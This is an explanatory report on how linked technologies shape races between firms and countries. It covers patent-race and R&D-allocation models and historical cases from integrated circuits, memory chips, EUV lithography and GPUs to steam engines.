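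If firms can't see one another's progress, the pursuer doesn't know when to switch. In the fastest equilibrium that Kim and Poggi consider, with μ at 0.25, both firms search full-time for the new method for 16 months. By then each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other has found it. After that, a firm that still hasn't found it spends a sixth of its effort searching and the rest on the old method.

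### Why a firm might hide the tool

Now suppose a firm can patent the new method and license it to its rival. Sharing would leave the two firms better off overall, since they would finish sooner and spend less. The middle row of the table shows why the firm's decision to share depends on the size of the prize.

If the finder licenses the new method to its rival, both firms use it and each has a 50% chance of winning. Kim and Poggi let the finder set the price, so it can charge the rival everything the licence is worth. Leaving costs aside, the licence is worth 21% of the prize, because it raises the rival's chance of winning from 29% to 50%. The finder therefore gets about 71% of the prize's value on average, 50% from its own chance of winning and 21% from the fee.

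If the finder keeps quiet, the rival goes on searching because it doesn't know that it should rush. The rival then has a 25% chance of winning, and the finder has 75%. Secrecy gains the finder about 3.6% of the prize but gives up cost savings worth nearly 1.9 years of one firm's research spending. Secrecy is therefore the better choice once the prize exceeds about 52 years' spending, which is 5.2 times the expected cost of developing the product alone with the old method.

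The 5.2 figure also assumes that the prior-use defence always works. This legal rule lets a firm keep using a method it found before someone else patented it. If the defence often fails, secrecy is risky because a rival may find the method later, patent it and shut out the firm that found it first. In this example, if the defence succeeds two-thirds of the time or less, the firm that finds the method first shares it, however large the prize.

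Above the threshold, firms may still disclose some of the time. Kim and Poggi prove that in a related case, where the method is hard to find but extremely good (for example, μ = 0.2 and λH = 0.5), both firms can settle on complete secrecy if the prize and the legal protection are large enough. Together, their results mean that raising the prize can slow innovation. Too small a prize attracts no research, a moderate one gets firms to research and share, and a very large one may make them hide discoveries that would speed up everyone else.

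In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) asked firms how many of their competitors had adopted AI and robotics, and most guessed far too low. When the researchers gave the true figures to a random half of the firms, those firms planned to use more robots, but their plans for AI did not change significantly. Adopting a technology is easier to observe than inventing one, so firms probably know even less about their rivals' research.

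Hidden progress helps whichever firm is making it, whether leader or pursuer. In the stepwise race of Fudenberg and colleagues, a delay in observing rivals lets a pursuer gain on the leader unnoticed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of AI companies that might agree to slow down, secrecy instead helps a company pull ahead. An AI company's internal systems can be better than the ones it has released, and its rival sees them only after a lag. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement.

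### When a product needs two parts

Kim and Poggi's new method is useful but not essential. *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects* (Choi and Gerlach, 2011) models two inventions that are both essential, so neither is worth anything alone. Two firms compete over two periods, and each can work on one invention per period. A firm that patents both inventions takes the whole market. If each firm patents one, they split the market. If both firms make the same invention at the same time, chance decides which of them gets the patent.

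Suppose the easy part is certain to succeed and the hard part has a 50% chance per attempt. It is sensible for the firms to divide the work, because the hard part then gets one attempt in the first period and, if that fails, two in the second. The chance that both parts are ready by the end of the second period is 87.5%. If both firms start on the easy part, one effort is wasted and the chance falls to 75%.

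Yet both firms start on the easy part. When they divide the work, the firm with the hard part expects 11/32 of the market's value and its rival expects 17/32. By switching to the easy part, the first firm raises its expected share to 12/32. A patent on the easy part quickly gives its owner a claim on the final product, and the owner can then demand half from anyone who completes the hard part.

Firms crowd into the easier part only if it is easy enough. If the hard part has a 50% chance of success, the easier part's chance must be above about 79%. If both parts are difficult, the firms divide the work, because duplicating it would be too wasteful even from their own point of view. Choi and Gerlach find similar crowding with more than two firms and with no time limit.

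The result suggests that rivals in a race over linked technologies may put too much effort into the ones they can secure quickly and too little into the bottleneck. A firm that leads in the easy part may seem to be winning, but it can't sell anything until somebody solves the hard part.

To keep firms from crowding into the easy part of a technology, Choi and Gerlach propose letting both firms use an invention that they made at the same time. Each firm then gains less by rushing for the easy part, and the two divide the work. But this rule is close to the prior-use right that encourages secrecy in Kim and Poggi's model, so it may also make firms less willing to share the tools they discover. Neither model includes both effects, so they can't show which would matter more in practice.

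### Countries that draw on one another's research

A government's problem differs from a firm's because it supports research in many fields at once, and some of the benefit of research in each field goes to other fields, sometimes abroad. In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (2021, revised 2024), Liu and Ma ask how a country should divide a fixed number of researchers among fields. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, they measure links between fields by patent citations, but they use over 36 million patents from more than 40 patent offices.

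In their model, each field's researchers are more productive when there is more knowledge in the fields they draw on. Let ω*ij* be the share of its outside and inside knowledge that field *i* takes from field *j*, and let *vj* be field *j*'s share of what consumers buy. The best share of researchers for field *j* is

*rj* = (1 − *d*) · *vj* + *d* · Σ *ri* · ω*ij*

where the sum covers all fields *i*. The number *d* is between 0 and 1. It is higher when the government is more patient and when spillovers arrive faster. If *d* is close to 0, only the direct value to consumers counts. If it is close to 1, researchers should go to the fields that others draw on, and to the fields that those fields draw on, and so on back through the network. Medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the most central.

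In a hypothetical economy with two fields, chips are 10% of what consumers buy and cars are 90%. Chip research takes 90% of its knowledge from chips and 10% from cars, while car research takes 40% from chips and 60% from cars. With *d* at 0.9, about 67% of researchers should work on chips. An impatient government would assign closer to 10%, which is chips' share of consumption.

The best share of researchers for chips is lower when a country's inventors take some of their knowledge from abroad, because a discovery at home then does less for later domestic discoveries. If the share of knowledge that comes from home is the same in every field, the effect is to multiply *d* by that share, as if the government had become less patient. In the example, the best share for chips falls from 67% to 42% if inventors take 70% of their knowledge from home, and to 25% if they take 40%.

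Real countries differ by about this much. Some 70% of the citations in American patents are to other American patents. In Japan the average domestic share rose from 65% in 2000 to 77% in 2010, while in China, South Korea and Germany it was well below 50%. Liu and Ma estimate that dividing research among fields in the best way, rather than as it was divided in 2010, would have been worth as much to Americans as consuming 8% more every year. The equivalent gain was 5.6% in China and about 4% in Germany and South Korea. The United States has more to gain because more of the benefit stays at home, not because its research was especially badly divided. Semiconductors were among the fields that received too little research.

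Liu and Ma provide evidence that the citations track real help, using changes in tax rules that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. When tax changes raised patenting in upstream fields, patenting later rose in the fields that cite them, but not the other way round. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because two fields that merely boomed together would not respond in one direction only.

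On this account, links between technologies help pursuers, because a country that is behind can draw on upstream knowledge from abroad, let others fund much of the basic work, and concentrate on fields closer to its own consumers. But Liu and Ma's main model doesn't describe a race, because each government takes foreign knowledge as given, loses nothing when another country advances, and never worries that the supply might stop. A government that did worry would plan as if its inventors relied more on domestic knowledge. In the chip and car example, a country that gets 40% of its knowledge at home but expects to lose the rest would raise its chip share from 25% towards 67%.

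### What tips the balance

A tool favours the firm that found it if it stays private, but sharing it helps the pursuers. In the middle row of the Kim and Poggi example, the finder's chance of winning is 71% if the tool stays private and 50% if both firms have it, although the finder can collect a fee for sharing it. The advantage of a private tool may also grow over time. In the two-technology growth model, a firm with a one-year head start stays exactly one year ahead, but with strong links (both exponents at 0.6) its technology is 41% better than the pursuer's after five years and about twice as good after twenty. With weaker links (both at 0.4), it is 30% better after five years and 21% better after twenty.

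Sharing narrows a gap but doesn't by itself reverse it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI, includes a simple model of this. The leader advances at speed ν. The pursuer advances at speed *a* through its own research and also picks up a fraction δ of the gap each year. The gap then settles at

(ν − *a*) / δ

Suppose the leader gains 10 points a year on some test, while the pursuer gains 6 from its own research plus half of the gap between them from leaked knowledge. The pursuer ends up 8 points behind, or about ten months at the leader's pace. If leakage doubles, it ends up 4 points behind. However fast knowledge leaks, the pursuer can't overtake a leader that gains at least as many points a year as the pursuer's own research provides.

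AI has something like this pattern at present. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes open models repeatedly closing the gap to the frontier within months. It adds that frontier companies are trying to stop others from copying them cheaply, so the leakage may not continue at the same rate. The type of link matters too. *Artificial intelligence and competitive edges* (Marra and Cartone, 2026) studies AI spillovers between countries. It finds that available data, which countries can share, helps them exchange technical knowledge, while investment in infrastructure, such as chips that only one country can install, sharpens the competition between them.

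Time lags can help either side. A long delay between finding a tool and finishing the product gives pursuers time to respond. In the Kim and Poggi example, with μ at 0.25, the firm left behind has a 29% chance of winning when the new method takes four years on average to yield a product. If it took one year, the pursuer's best chance would be 10%. A long delay in copying the tool helps the leader. A design can leak in an afternoon, but a pursuer that also needs a new factory will be behind for years.

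Finally, whether links help the leader or the pursuers depends on whether one competitor holds every necessary part. In Choi and Gerlach's model, a firm with both patents takes everything and a firm with one gets half, however easy its part was to invent. A pursuer that controls a single essential component can therefore bargain with a leader that is ahead in everything else. A leader that has the whole chain needs nobody's permission, and can keep improvements in one part for use in the others. Few competitors have the whole chain. ASML, for example, has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines but makes neither chips nor AI models.

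### Where states differ from firms

The patent models assume a single prize and a finish line, which fits a race for a vaccine better than a contest for national power. Second place in AI is worth a great deal if a country can use the technology in its hospitals, factories and army. According to *The Great AI Game*, most states can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and deny that the contest between the United States and China is a race. If they are right, ε-preemption hardly applies to that contest, because a country that is slightly behind has no reason to give up.

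A firm quits when it expects to lose money, but governments often pay for research at a loss for security or prestige, and a government that fears its rival may spend more after falling behind. The sharp predictions about followers dropping out are therefore especially doubtful for states. The licences in Kim and Poggi's model also rely on courts that can enforce them, and there may be no such court between hostile governments. Their result on secrecy probably still applies, since a state that thinks the stakes are enormous has the same reason to hide an enabling discovery and no patent to gain by disclosing it.

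A state is also not a single player. American AI companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones, and when one hides its work from a domestic rival, the rest of the country can't use it either. In most models of patent races, the loser forfeits only the prize and what it spent on research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead assumes that research by either firm raises the risk of a disaster that harms both, so a large lead may be worth less than it appears.

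Governments can also cut a pursuer off from chips or machines it already depends on, whereas a leader in the patent models can only refuse to share new tools.

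## How did coupled advances change who led in computing?

The lead in computing has changed several times since 1960, often after an advance in a related technology. Missiles needed small computers, personal computers needed processors, chipmakers needed light of shorter wavelengths, and video games needed fast graphics. Historians and company accounts record who gained from each link, and in most cases someone had published a forecast at the time.

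*Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) gives a general account of such changes, based on six industries ranging from steel to wine. A latecomer country usually enters an industry with low costs and slowly learns the leader's methods, but it rarely takes the lead that way. To overtake, it needs a "window of opportunity", which may be a new technology, a shift in demand or a new public policy. Motorola, for example, dominated analogue mobile phones and kept investing heavily in them as digital networks spread. Nokia, helped by European support for a single digital standard, took the lead in 1998.

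A latecomer needs engineers, money and suppliers to use the window of opportunity, and it helps if the leader responds late. Leaders often do, because they get more out of the old technology than anyone else, so they have the least reason to drop it. Lee and Malerba call this the "incumbent trap". They admit that staying with the old technology may look like a mistake only in hindsight, since a new technology often costs more and works less reliably at first.

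New technologies, demand or policies appear almost constantly, so it is easy to find a window once the lead has changed. Memory chips are also a weak test of the theory, because they are one of the six industries Lee and Malerba started from. *A history-friendly model of the successive changes in industrial leadership* (Landini, Lee and Malerba, 2017) likewise presents a simulation of these cycles designed around mobile phones and semiconductors. Lithography and graphics processors are fairer tests because neither is among the six.

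### Integrated circuits, missiles and Apollo

*Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) lists the leading American transistor makers of 1955. Several, including Philco, Sylvania, General Electric and RCA, had grown with the radio and vacuum-tube business. Texas Instruments ranked fifth. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit, which puts transistors and other components on one piece of semiconductor. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor, a start-up, worked out how to mass-produce integrated circuits.

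The first integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced. IBM, the largest private customer of the semiconductor companies, decided against them for its System/360 computers. Missile and spacecraft guidance created a market for them, because weight and failed connections mattered more than price there. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. At first there was hardly any other demand, as Slomovic's figures for American shipments show.

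| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% |

Estimates for single years differ. For 1965, Slomovic puts the government share at 72%, while Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, puts it at 55%. Both show the share falling steeply, to 10% by 1978 in Mowery's figures.

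The Computer History Museum's *1962* reports that Apollo used about 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, which comes to $4–6 million. Large orders brought prices down fast. RadioLocman's *No Electronics, No Moon Landing* reports that Fairchild's price to the programme fell from $120 to $10 between December 1961 and October 1962. Small orders remained expensive. In March 1963, Westinghouse charged $77.60 each for 125 circuits.

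Much of the fall in costs came from experience in making the devices. Mowery cites an estimate that costs dropped by 20 to 30% each time the total number of devices ever made doubled. If an industry has made only 1,000 circuits, an order for 200,000 more means between seven and eight doublings, enough to cut costs by 82 to 93%. In an industry that had already made 10 million, the same order would cut costs by about 1%. A small customer can therefore greatly reduce an industry's costs if it buys early.

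The United States kept its lead in semiconductors, but the ranking of American firms changed. By 1964, Texas Instruments and Fairchild together held half the market for integrated circuits, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). By 1975, Philco, Sylvania and General Electric had dropped out of Slomovic's list of the top ten firms, and Intel, founded in 1968, had joined it.

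Newcomers did well partly because the government bought semiconductors as well as funding research. In 1959, firms new to the industry received 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of sales, Mowery reports. Kilby had no government funding, but Texas Instruments knew what the military wanted to buy. The armed services' own research programmes backed other ways of shrinking electronics, including one on which the Army spent $26 million, mainly at RCA. Still, the government paid directly or indirectly for 40 to 45% of the industry's research between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, according to an estimate cited by the National Academies.

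Forecasts for integrated circuits were poor until prices began to fall, and then became fairly good. Engineers were still arguing in 1963 over whether integrated circuits were the right solution, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, and IBM did not ship a computer with them until 1969. In November 1965, Electronics World put that year's sales at about $60 million. Herman Fialkov of General Instrument quoted a projection of $80–90 million for 1965 and $400 million for 1968. Actual sales were $79 million in 1965 and $312 million in 1968, and they passed $400 million in 1969, about a year later than projected.

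Access to technology, as well as orders, helped new firms rise. Under an antitrust settlement in 1956, AT&T licensed its transistor patents to any firm at low rates. The military also required its suppliers to share designs with a second manufacturer, which spread know-how. European defence ministries gave most of their contracts to established suppliers, and no new European firm rose as Texas Instruments had. But American military spending was also much larger, so we can't use this comparison to separate the effect of the amount spent from the effect of how the government spent it.

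In Lee and Malerba's terms, demand and policy together opened this window of opportunity. Their "incumbent trap", in which leading firms fall behind because they stay with existing technology, explains less here. IBM passed over integrated circuits in the early 1960s and used its own hybrid modules instead, yet it still went on to dominate the computer industry with the System/360.

### Memory chips and microprocessors

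In the mid-1970s American companies sold nearly all the world's DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. A new generation with four times the capacity arrived about every two and a half years, according to the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Each generation required new tooling, which by the mid-1980s cost well over $100 million for a production line. The leader therefore had to replace much of its equipment at the same time as its competitors, and a six-month delay could decide who won a generation.

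Japan's large electronics companies had an advantage because they made both chips and the products that used them. NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba also made computers and telephone equipment, and used up to a fifth of the chips they produced. This gave their chip divisions a guaranteed first customer, and the other businesses could support those divisions in bad years. From 1970 to 1985, Japanese companies put about 35% of their chip sales into plant and equipment, compared with 20% for American companies that sold chips to others. The Japanese government also coordinated a research project that helped them develop the basic technology.

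Lee and Malerba date Japan's lead in memory chips from 1982. By 1986 the American share of DRAM sales had fallen below 5%. The Defense Science Board estimated that Japan's share of the world market for all chips rose from 20% in 1975 to slightly over 45% in 1986, just ahead of the United States. These figures leave out companies such as IBM that made chips for their own use. With them included, the United States still led by 50% to 39%.

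The exchange rate exaggerated the final step in Japan's rise. The yen rose from an average of about 240 to the dollar in 1985 to about 170 in 1986, so unchanged sales in yen were worth 41% more in dollars. If all Japanese sales had been in yen and nothing else had changed, this would have raised Japan's share from 40% to about 48%. The yen's rise can't account for the collapse of American DRAM, which had begun years earlier, when a strong dollar made American chips expensive abroad.

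Japan's overall lead lasted only a few years. Intel abandoned DRAM in 1985 to concentrate on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. IBM had chosen an Intel processor for its personal computer in 1981, and a growing amount of software ran only on that processor and compatible ones. Faster processors allowed more ambitious programs, which gave people a reason to buy new computers, and the sales paid for the next processor. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg model this kind of two-way link. American firms regained first place in the early 1990s and had about half of world chip sales by 1997.

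The lead in memory chips passed from Japan to South Korea rather than back to US firms. Samsung overtook Japanese firms in 1993 after working on two generations of memory at once and investing through downturns, when its rivals were cautious. In the early 2020s, Samsung and SK Hynix, another South Korean company, still took about 70% of the world's DRAM revenue.

In 1987 the Defense Science Board expected the United States to fall much further than it did, warning that American firms might very soon be able to compete only in small speciality markets. DRAM drove advances in manufacturing methods that other chips also used, so the Board thought processor production was likely to follow memory production abroad. It expected makers of chip equipment to follow too, and the American share of that market had already dropped from over 90% to under 50%.

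The link from memory to processors was weaker than the Board thought. Much of a processor's value lay in its design and the software that ran on it, and Japanese firms' lead in manufacturing gave them neither. Slomovic, writing a year after the Board, noted that Japanese domination had not materialised. The paper also reported a more accurate forecast from the head of Cypress, a small Californian chipmaker, who expected the market to break up into many specialised products.

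The Board's warning may have helped prevent what it predicted. Partly because of it, the federal government agreed to pay half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 American chipmakers. Members were unwilling to share their most sensitive methods, and the consortium turned to helping equipment suppliers. Mowery calls its effects controversial. American market shares rose in the early 1990s, but much of the gain came from Japan's decline and from new Korean and Taiwanese factories, which bought American equipment.

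Trade policy is another explanation for Korea's rise. A 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan set a minimum price for DRAM in the American market. It gave Japanese producers a windfall, but it also protected Korean firms from a price war while they were growing. The stronger yen then raised Japanese costs in dollars. Lee and Malerba count the agreement as a policy window. They also note that South Korea's government doubted the venture and did little to help Samsung enter.

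Lee and Malerba's idea of a technological window is less convincing here. New generations of memory arrived every few years, each opening a window, but the lead changed in 1982 and 1993 and has not changed since. They explain the later stability by the growing number of memory standards and by savings from producing DRAM and flash memory together, both of which favour a large incumbent. This explanation is plausible, but nobody could have used the theory in 1993 to predict that stability.

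### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Japan took the lead in chipmaking equipment after taking the lead in memory chips, as the Board had feared. By the 1990s Nikon and Canon dominated lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. ASML, which Philips had helped set up in the Netherlands in 1984, was a smaller competitor.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. For evenly spaced lines, the narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is

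line width = *k* · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor *k* depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. The best machines of the older type use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with an NA of only 0.33, the limit falls to about 10 nanometres.

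The linked technology was optics for very short wavelengths. In the mid-1980s, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT showed that mirrors could project an image with such light. Meanwhile, American national laboratories had learned to make suitable mirrors through their research on fusion and X-ray lasers. When federal funding for the lithography work ran out, Intel formed a consortium in 1997, initially with AMD and Motorola. The consortium spent about $250 million at three of the laboratories.

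Industry received mostly knowledge from the laboratories, but the government controlled the licences. It admitted ASML in 1999, after the company promised to do research and buy parts in the United States, and it kept Nikon and Canon out.

ASML was already ahead before EUV gave it a monopoly. It had passed Nikon in sales by the early 2000s, with machines that measured one wafer while printing another. It then did well with immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns with the light used before EUV.

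It also took far longer than anyone had forecast.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Expected start of mass production |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Intel's consortium | about 2005 |
| 2004 | Intel | 2009 |
| 2010 | ASML | about 2012–13 |

Between 2001 and 2010, the expected date for mass production moved back by seven or eight years, so nine years of work had brought it only a year or two closer. Samsung began mass production in October 2018, about 13 years after the first expected date, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC followed in 2019.

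The light source caused the longest delay. In ASML's machines, a nozzle fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum. A laser hits each droplet twice, once to flatten it and once to turn it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses. The best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it, which leaves about 2% after eleven reflections (0.7^11). Printing 125 wafers an hour required about 250 watts from the source. In 2011, the sources in ASML's early machines supplied roughly 10 watts. Cymer, an American light-source company that ASML bought in 2013, reached 250 watts in 2017.

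The requirement also rose during the delay, because chipmakers wanted finer patterns each year and finer patterns needed more light per square centimetre. A source that would have been good enough for the original date was too weak a few years later. Engineers also needed masks almost free of defects, thin films to keep dust off the masks, and coatings that reacted to very little light without leaving ragged edges. A machine missing even one of these could not make chips profitably.

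Improvements to the older technology made EUV less urgent. With immersion and repeated exposures, chipmakers could print patterns they had once expected to need EUV for. By 2012 the cost of this approach was rising steeply, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML and promised about €1.4 billion for its research. Demand from chipmakers was now helping to advance lithography.

Nikon and Canon may have lost to ASML partly because they were excluded from the American programme, although Nikon still built its own EUV prototypes before giving up. The decline of Japanese chipmakers probably mattered too, because both companies lost their best customers at home. The Defense Science Board had feared that American equipment makers would lose their customers in the same way. ASML may also have benefited from buying its optics from the German company Zeiss and its light sources from Cymer,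 while Nikon made more of its parts itself and had to keep up in all of them.

Lee and Malerba's account only partly fits. Policy favoured one pursuer by shutting out the leaders, but the new technology arrived some 15 years after the lead had changed. The account also leaves out what happened to Intel, which had organised the consortium and bought the largest stake in ASML. Intel's early spending had produced a machine that its rivals could buy, and Samsung and TSMC started mass production with EUV years before Intel did in 2023.

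### Graphics processors

In the 2000s, Intel made the processors in most personal computers and servers. Nvidia, a much smaller company, designed graphics processors (GPUs), mainly for people who played video games.

A game must calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second. Each pixel's colour hardly depends on the others, so a GPU uses a large number of simple arithmetic units side by side, whereas an ordinary processor has a few fast and flexible ones. Neural networks, the programs behind deep learning, also consist mainly of multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel. Gamers bought enough GPUs to pay for a new design every year or two, and university researchers could buy a GPU for a few hundred dollars.

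GPUs were hard to use for anything except graphics until Nvidia released CUDA, a set of programming tools, in 2007. CUDA worked on Nvidia's gaming cards as well as its expensive professional ones. In 2009 a group at Stanford trained neural networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network called AlexNet for five to six days on two gaming cards that had launched at about $500 each. AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry.

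Gaming had funded the hardware that deep learning needed, and deep learning then became a reason to buy more of it. The companies' accounts show that this happened slowly at first. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so the table compares each one with Intel's previous calendar year. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Nvidia's year to January | Nvidia: games | Nvidia: data centres | Nvidia: total | Intel: total |
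|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 55.4 |
| 2020 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 72.0 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 63.1 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 130.5 | 53.1 |

More than three years after AlexNet, data centres brought in only about 7% of Nvidia's revenue. The year that ended in January 2023 was the first in which they brought in more than gaming. So for about a decade after GPUs had proved useful for AI, gaming revenue funded much of their development.

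A neighbouring market became larger than Intel's. Nvidia did not displace Intel in Intel's own market, since Intel's sales grew for much of this period. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest $5 billion in Intel.

Hardly anyone forecast this. In 2008 Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive who later became the company's chief executive, predicted that CUDA would be a footnote in the history of computing. Nvidia itself first promoted CUDA for scientific and engineering calculations, because even among AI researchers, few were then interested in neural networks.

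Intel saw that parallel chips mattered and responded with Larrabee, a graphics chip built from many small versions of its existing processor design. It cancelled Larrabee as a graphics product in 2009. Intel's attempt to reach a new market by stretching its old technology is a good example of Lee and Malerba's incumbent trap. Their account of latecomers fits Nvidia less well. In that account, latecomers respond to a window of opportunity once it opens, but Nvidia released CUDA five years before AlexNet showed its most valuable use.

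Intel's troubles also had causes unrelated to AI. It planned to introduce a new generation of its manufacturing process in 2016 but did not make chips with it in large volumes until 2019. Nvidia had no factories of its own and relied on companies such as TSMC to make its chips. Intel's delay helps explain why it lost sales of ordinary processors to AMD, but Nvidia would probably have outgrown Intel even without it.

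Comparing Nvidia with AMD is also the best way to check how much the games market explains Nvidia's lead. AMD had sold graphics cards since it bought ATI in 2006, and from 2013 its chips ran both the PlayStation 4 and the Xbox One. Gamers therefore paid for AMD's graphics technology too, but AMD had no software that researchers used as widely as Nvidia's CUDA. In 2024 it sold a little over $5 billion of AI processors for data centres, less than a twentieth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

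## What do steam, electricity and missiles show?

The computing cases mostly concern companies and cover a few decades. Steam engines, coal mines, ironworks and machine shops formed a feedback loop that lasted well over a century.

### Steam, coal and iron

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of an English coal mine. It turned only about 0.5% of the energy in its fuel into useful work, according to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. On every stroke the engine heated its cylinder with steam and then cooled it with water, so a lot of coal went into reheating the cylinder. Few customers could afford to run one. Coal mines could, because they had fuel on site and draining their deeper, flooded seams gave them more coal to sell.

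Some of that coal went to ironworks. British ironmakers had relied on charcoal, which takes a lot of wood to make. In 1709, Abraham Darby began smelting iron with coke, a fuel made from coal. His firm was soon casting engine cylinders in iron, which cost much less than brass. Engines in turn helped the ironworks, first by pumping water back up to the wheels that drove the bellows and later by blowing air into the furnaces directly.

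Better engines also needed better tools. James Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769. It drew the used steam into a second chamber to cool, so the cylinder could stay hot. But the piston had to fit closely, and nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon, and soon built another for cylinders. Watt's first two commercial engines started work in 1776, and one of them blew air into Wilkinson's furnace. Watt had also been short of money, so the difficulty of boring cylinders explains only part of the seven-year delay, but a forecaster in 1769 would still have had to know about cannon-making to get the date right.

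*A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* defines duty, a measure of fuel efficiency that Watt introduced, as the number of pounds an engine can lift one foot by burning a bushel of coal. It reports that the engineer John Smeaton found an average duty of 5.59 million for fifteen engines at Newcastle in 1769. If a bushel weighed 84 pounds, those engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (one horsepower for one hour). The table gives later results in the same unit.

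| Engine | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|
| Newcastle engines, 1769 (average) | 30 |
| Smeaton's best Newcomen engine | 17.6 |
| Watt's engine with separate condenser | 8.8 |
| Typical ocean steamship, 1860s | 5 |
| Ships' engines, 1881 | 1.8 |
| Ships' engines, about ten years later | 1.5 |

Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) reports Smeaton's comparison with Watt's engine. The 1860s figure comes from *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), and the last two come from *A Review of Marine Engineering*. Those two make the engines look slightly better than they were, because engineers measured the power inside the cylinder, before losses to friction. Ships and pumps also had different needs, and some pumps used fuel far more efficiently than the ships did. In 1869 Scientific American's *“Waste” and “Economy” of Fuel* reported that Cornish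 pumping engines lifted 56,000 tons one foot per bushel of coal. That is about 1.5 pounds per horsepower-hour. The magazine took this for an average, but it was probably a record.

Coal use fell about twentyfold in 120 years, or by roughly 2.5% a year. The loop kept progress going all that time, but the progress was uneven and nothing like the runaway growth that a strong enough loop can produce in theory. Materials still mattered at the end. Between 1881 and about 1890, the average steam pressure in ships' engines doubled, from 77 to 158 pounds per square inch, partly because boilermakers now had good, cheap steel. *A Review of Marine Engineering* forecast that the extra pressure would save about 19% of the coal, and the actual saving was 17%.

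### Why Britain was first, and why its advantage shrank

Britain already burned a great deal of coal. By 1800 coal supplied nine-tenths of its fuel energy, while plants, mainly wood, supplied 98% of the world's, according to *The Triumvirate* (2021). Newcomen's wasteful engine made sense only where coal was very cheap, as it was in many places in Britain. Once engines were running there, mechanics had a reason to improve them.

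Cheap coal can't be the whole explanation. The area around Liège, in what is now Belgium, had coal, ironworks and a Newcomen engine by the early 1720s, but it industrialised later than Britain and with the help of British machinery. Conditions varied within Britain as well. In *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800*, Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann compare the number of engines in each county with the price of coal and the number of water-power sites, textile mills and blast furnaces.

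Some of the best work on fuel efficiency took place in Cornwall, where coal was expensive because the copper and tin mines had to bring it in by sea. From 1811 the mine owners paid for a monthly report on the duty of local engines (the work they did per unit of coal), so every engineer could see which designs worked best.

The loop helped Britain while engines were inefficient, but as they improved it helped other countries too and gradually undermined Britain's advantage. An engine that burns 1.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour costs no more to fuel than one that burns 30 pounds, even if its coal is twenty times as expensive. Efficient engines were therefore economical in countries without cheap coal, and in new uses. When Alfred Holt launched the steamship *Agamemnon* in 1866 to carry tea from China, most investors thought the plan foolhardy, because an ordinary steamship would have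 had to fill most of its hold with coal.

### Who gains from a widely used technology?

Political scientists have long argued over how technology decides which country leads the world economy. One answer, the "leading sector" view, is that the leader dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or chemicals a century later. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a book review from the American think tank FAI, quotes Daniel Drezner's version, in which great powers have become dominant by nearly monopolising innovation in such industries. Early dominance brings high profits and exports, which pay for the next round of research.

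Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University disagrees in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely. In his view, the country that invents it, or sells the most of it in the early years, may gain little. The large gains come decades later, when ordinary firms in many industries have learned to use it. A country therefore needs a large supply of competent engineers and shared technical standards more than it needs a few brilliant laboratories.

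The years from 1870 to 1914 are the best test, because the two views point to different countries. Germany led in the new science-based industries. By 1913 its firms made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes and were also very strong in electrical equipment. If leading sectors decide the outcome, Germany should have overtaken Britain, but the United States did. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output per person rose from 77% of the British level in 1870 to 108% in 1913, while Germany's rose from 58% to 74%.

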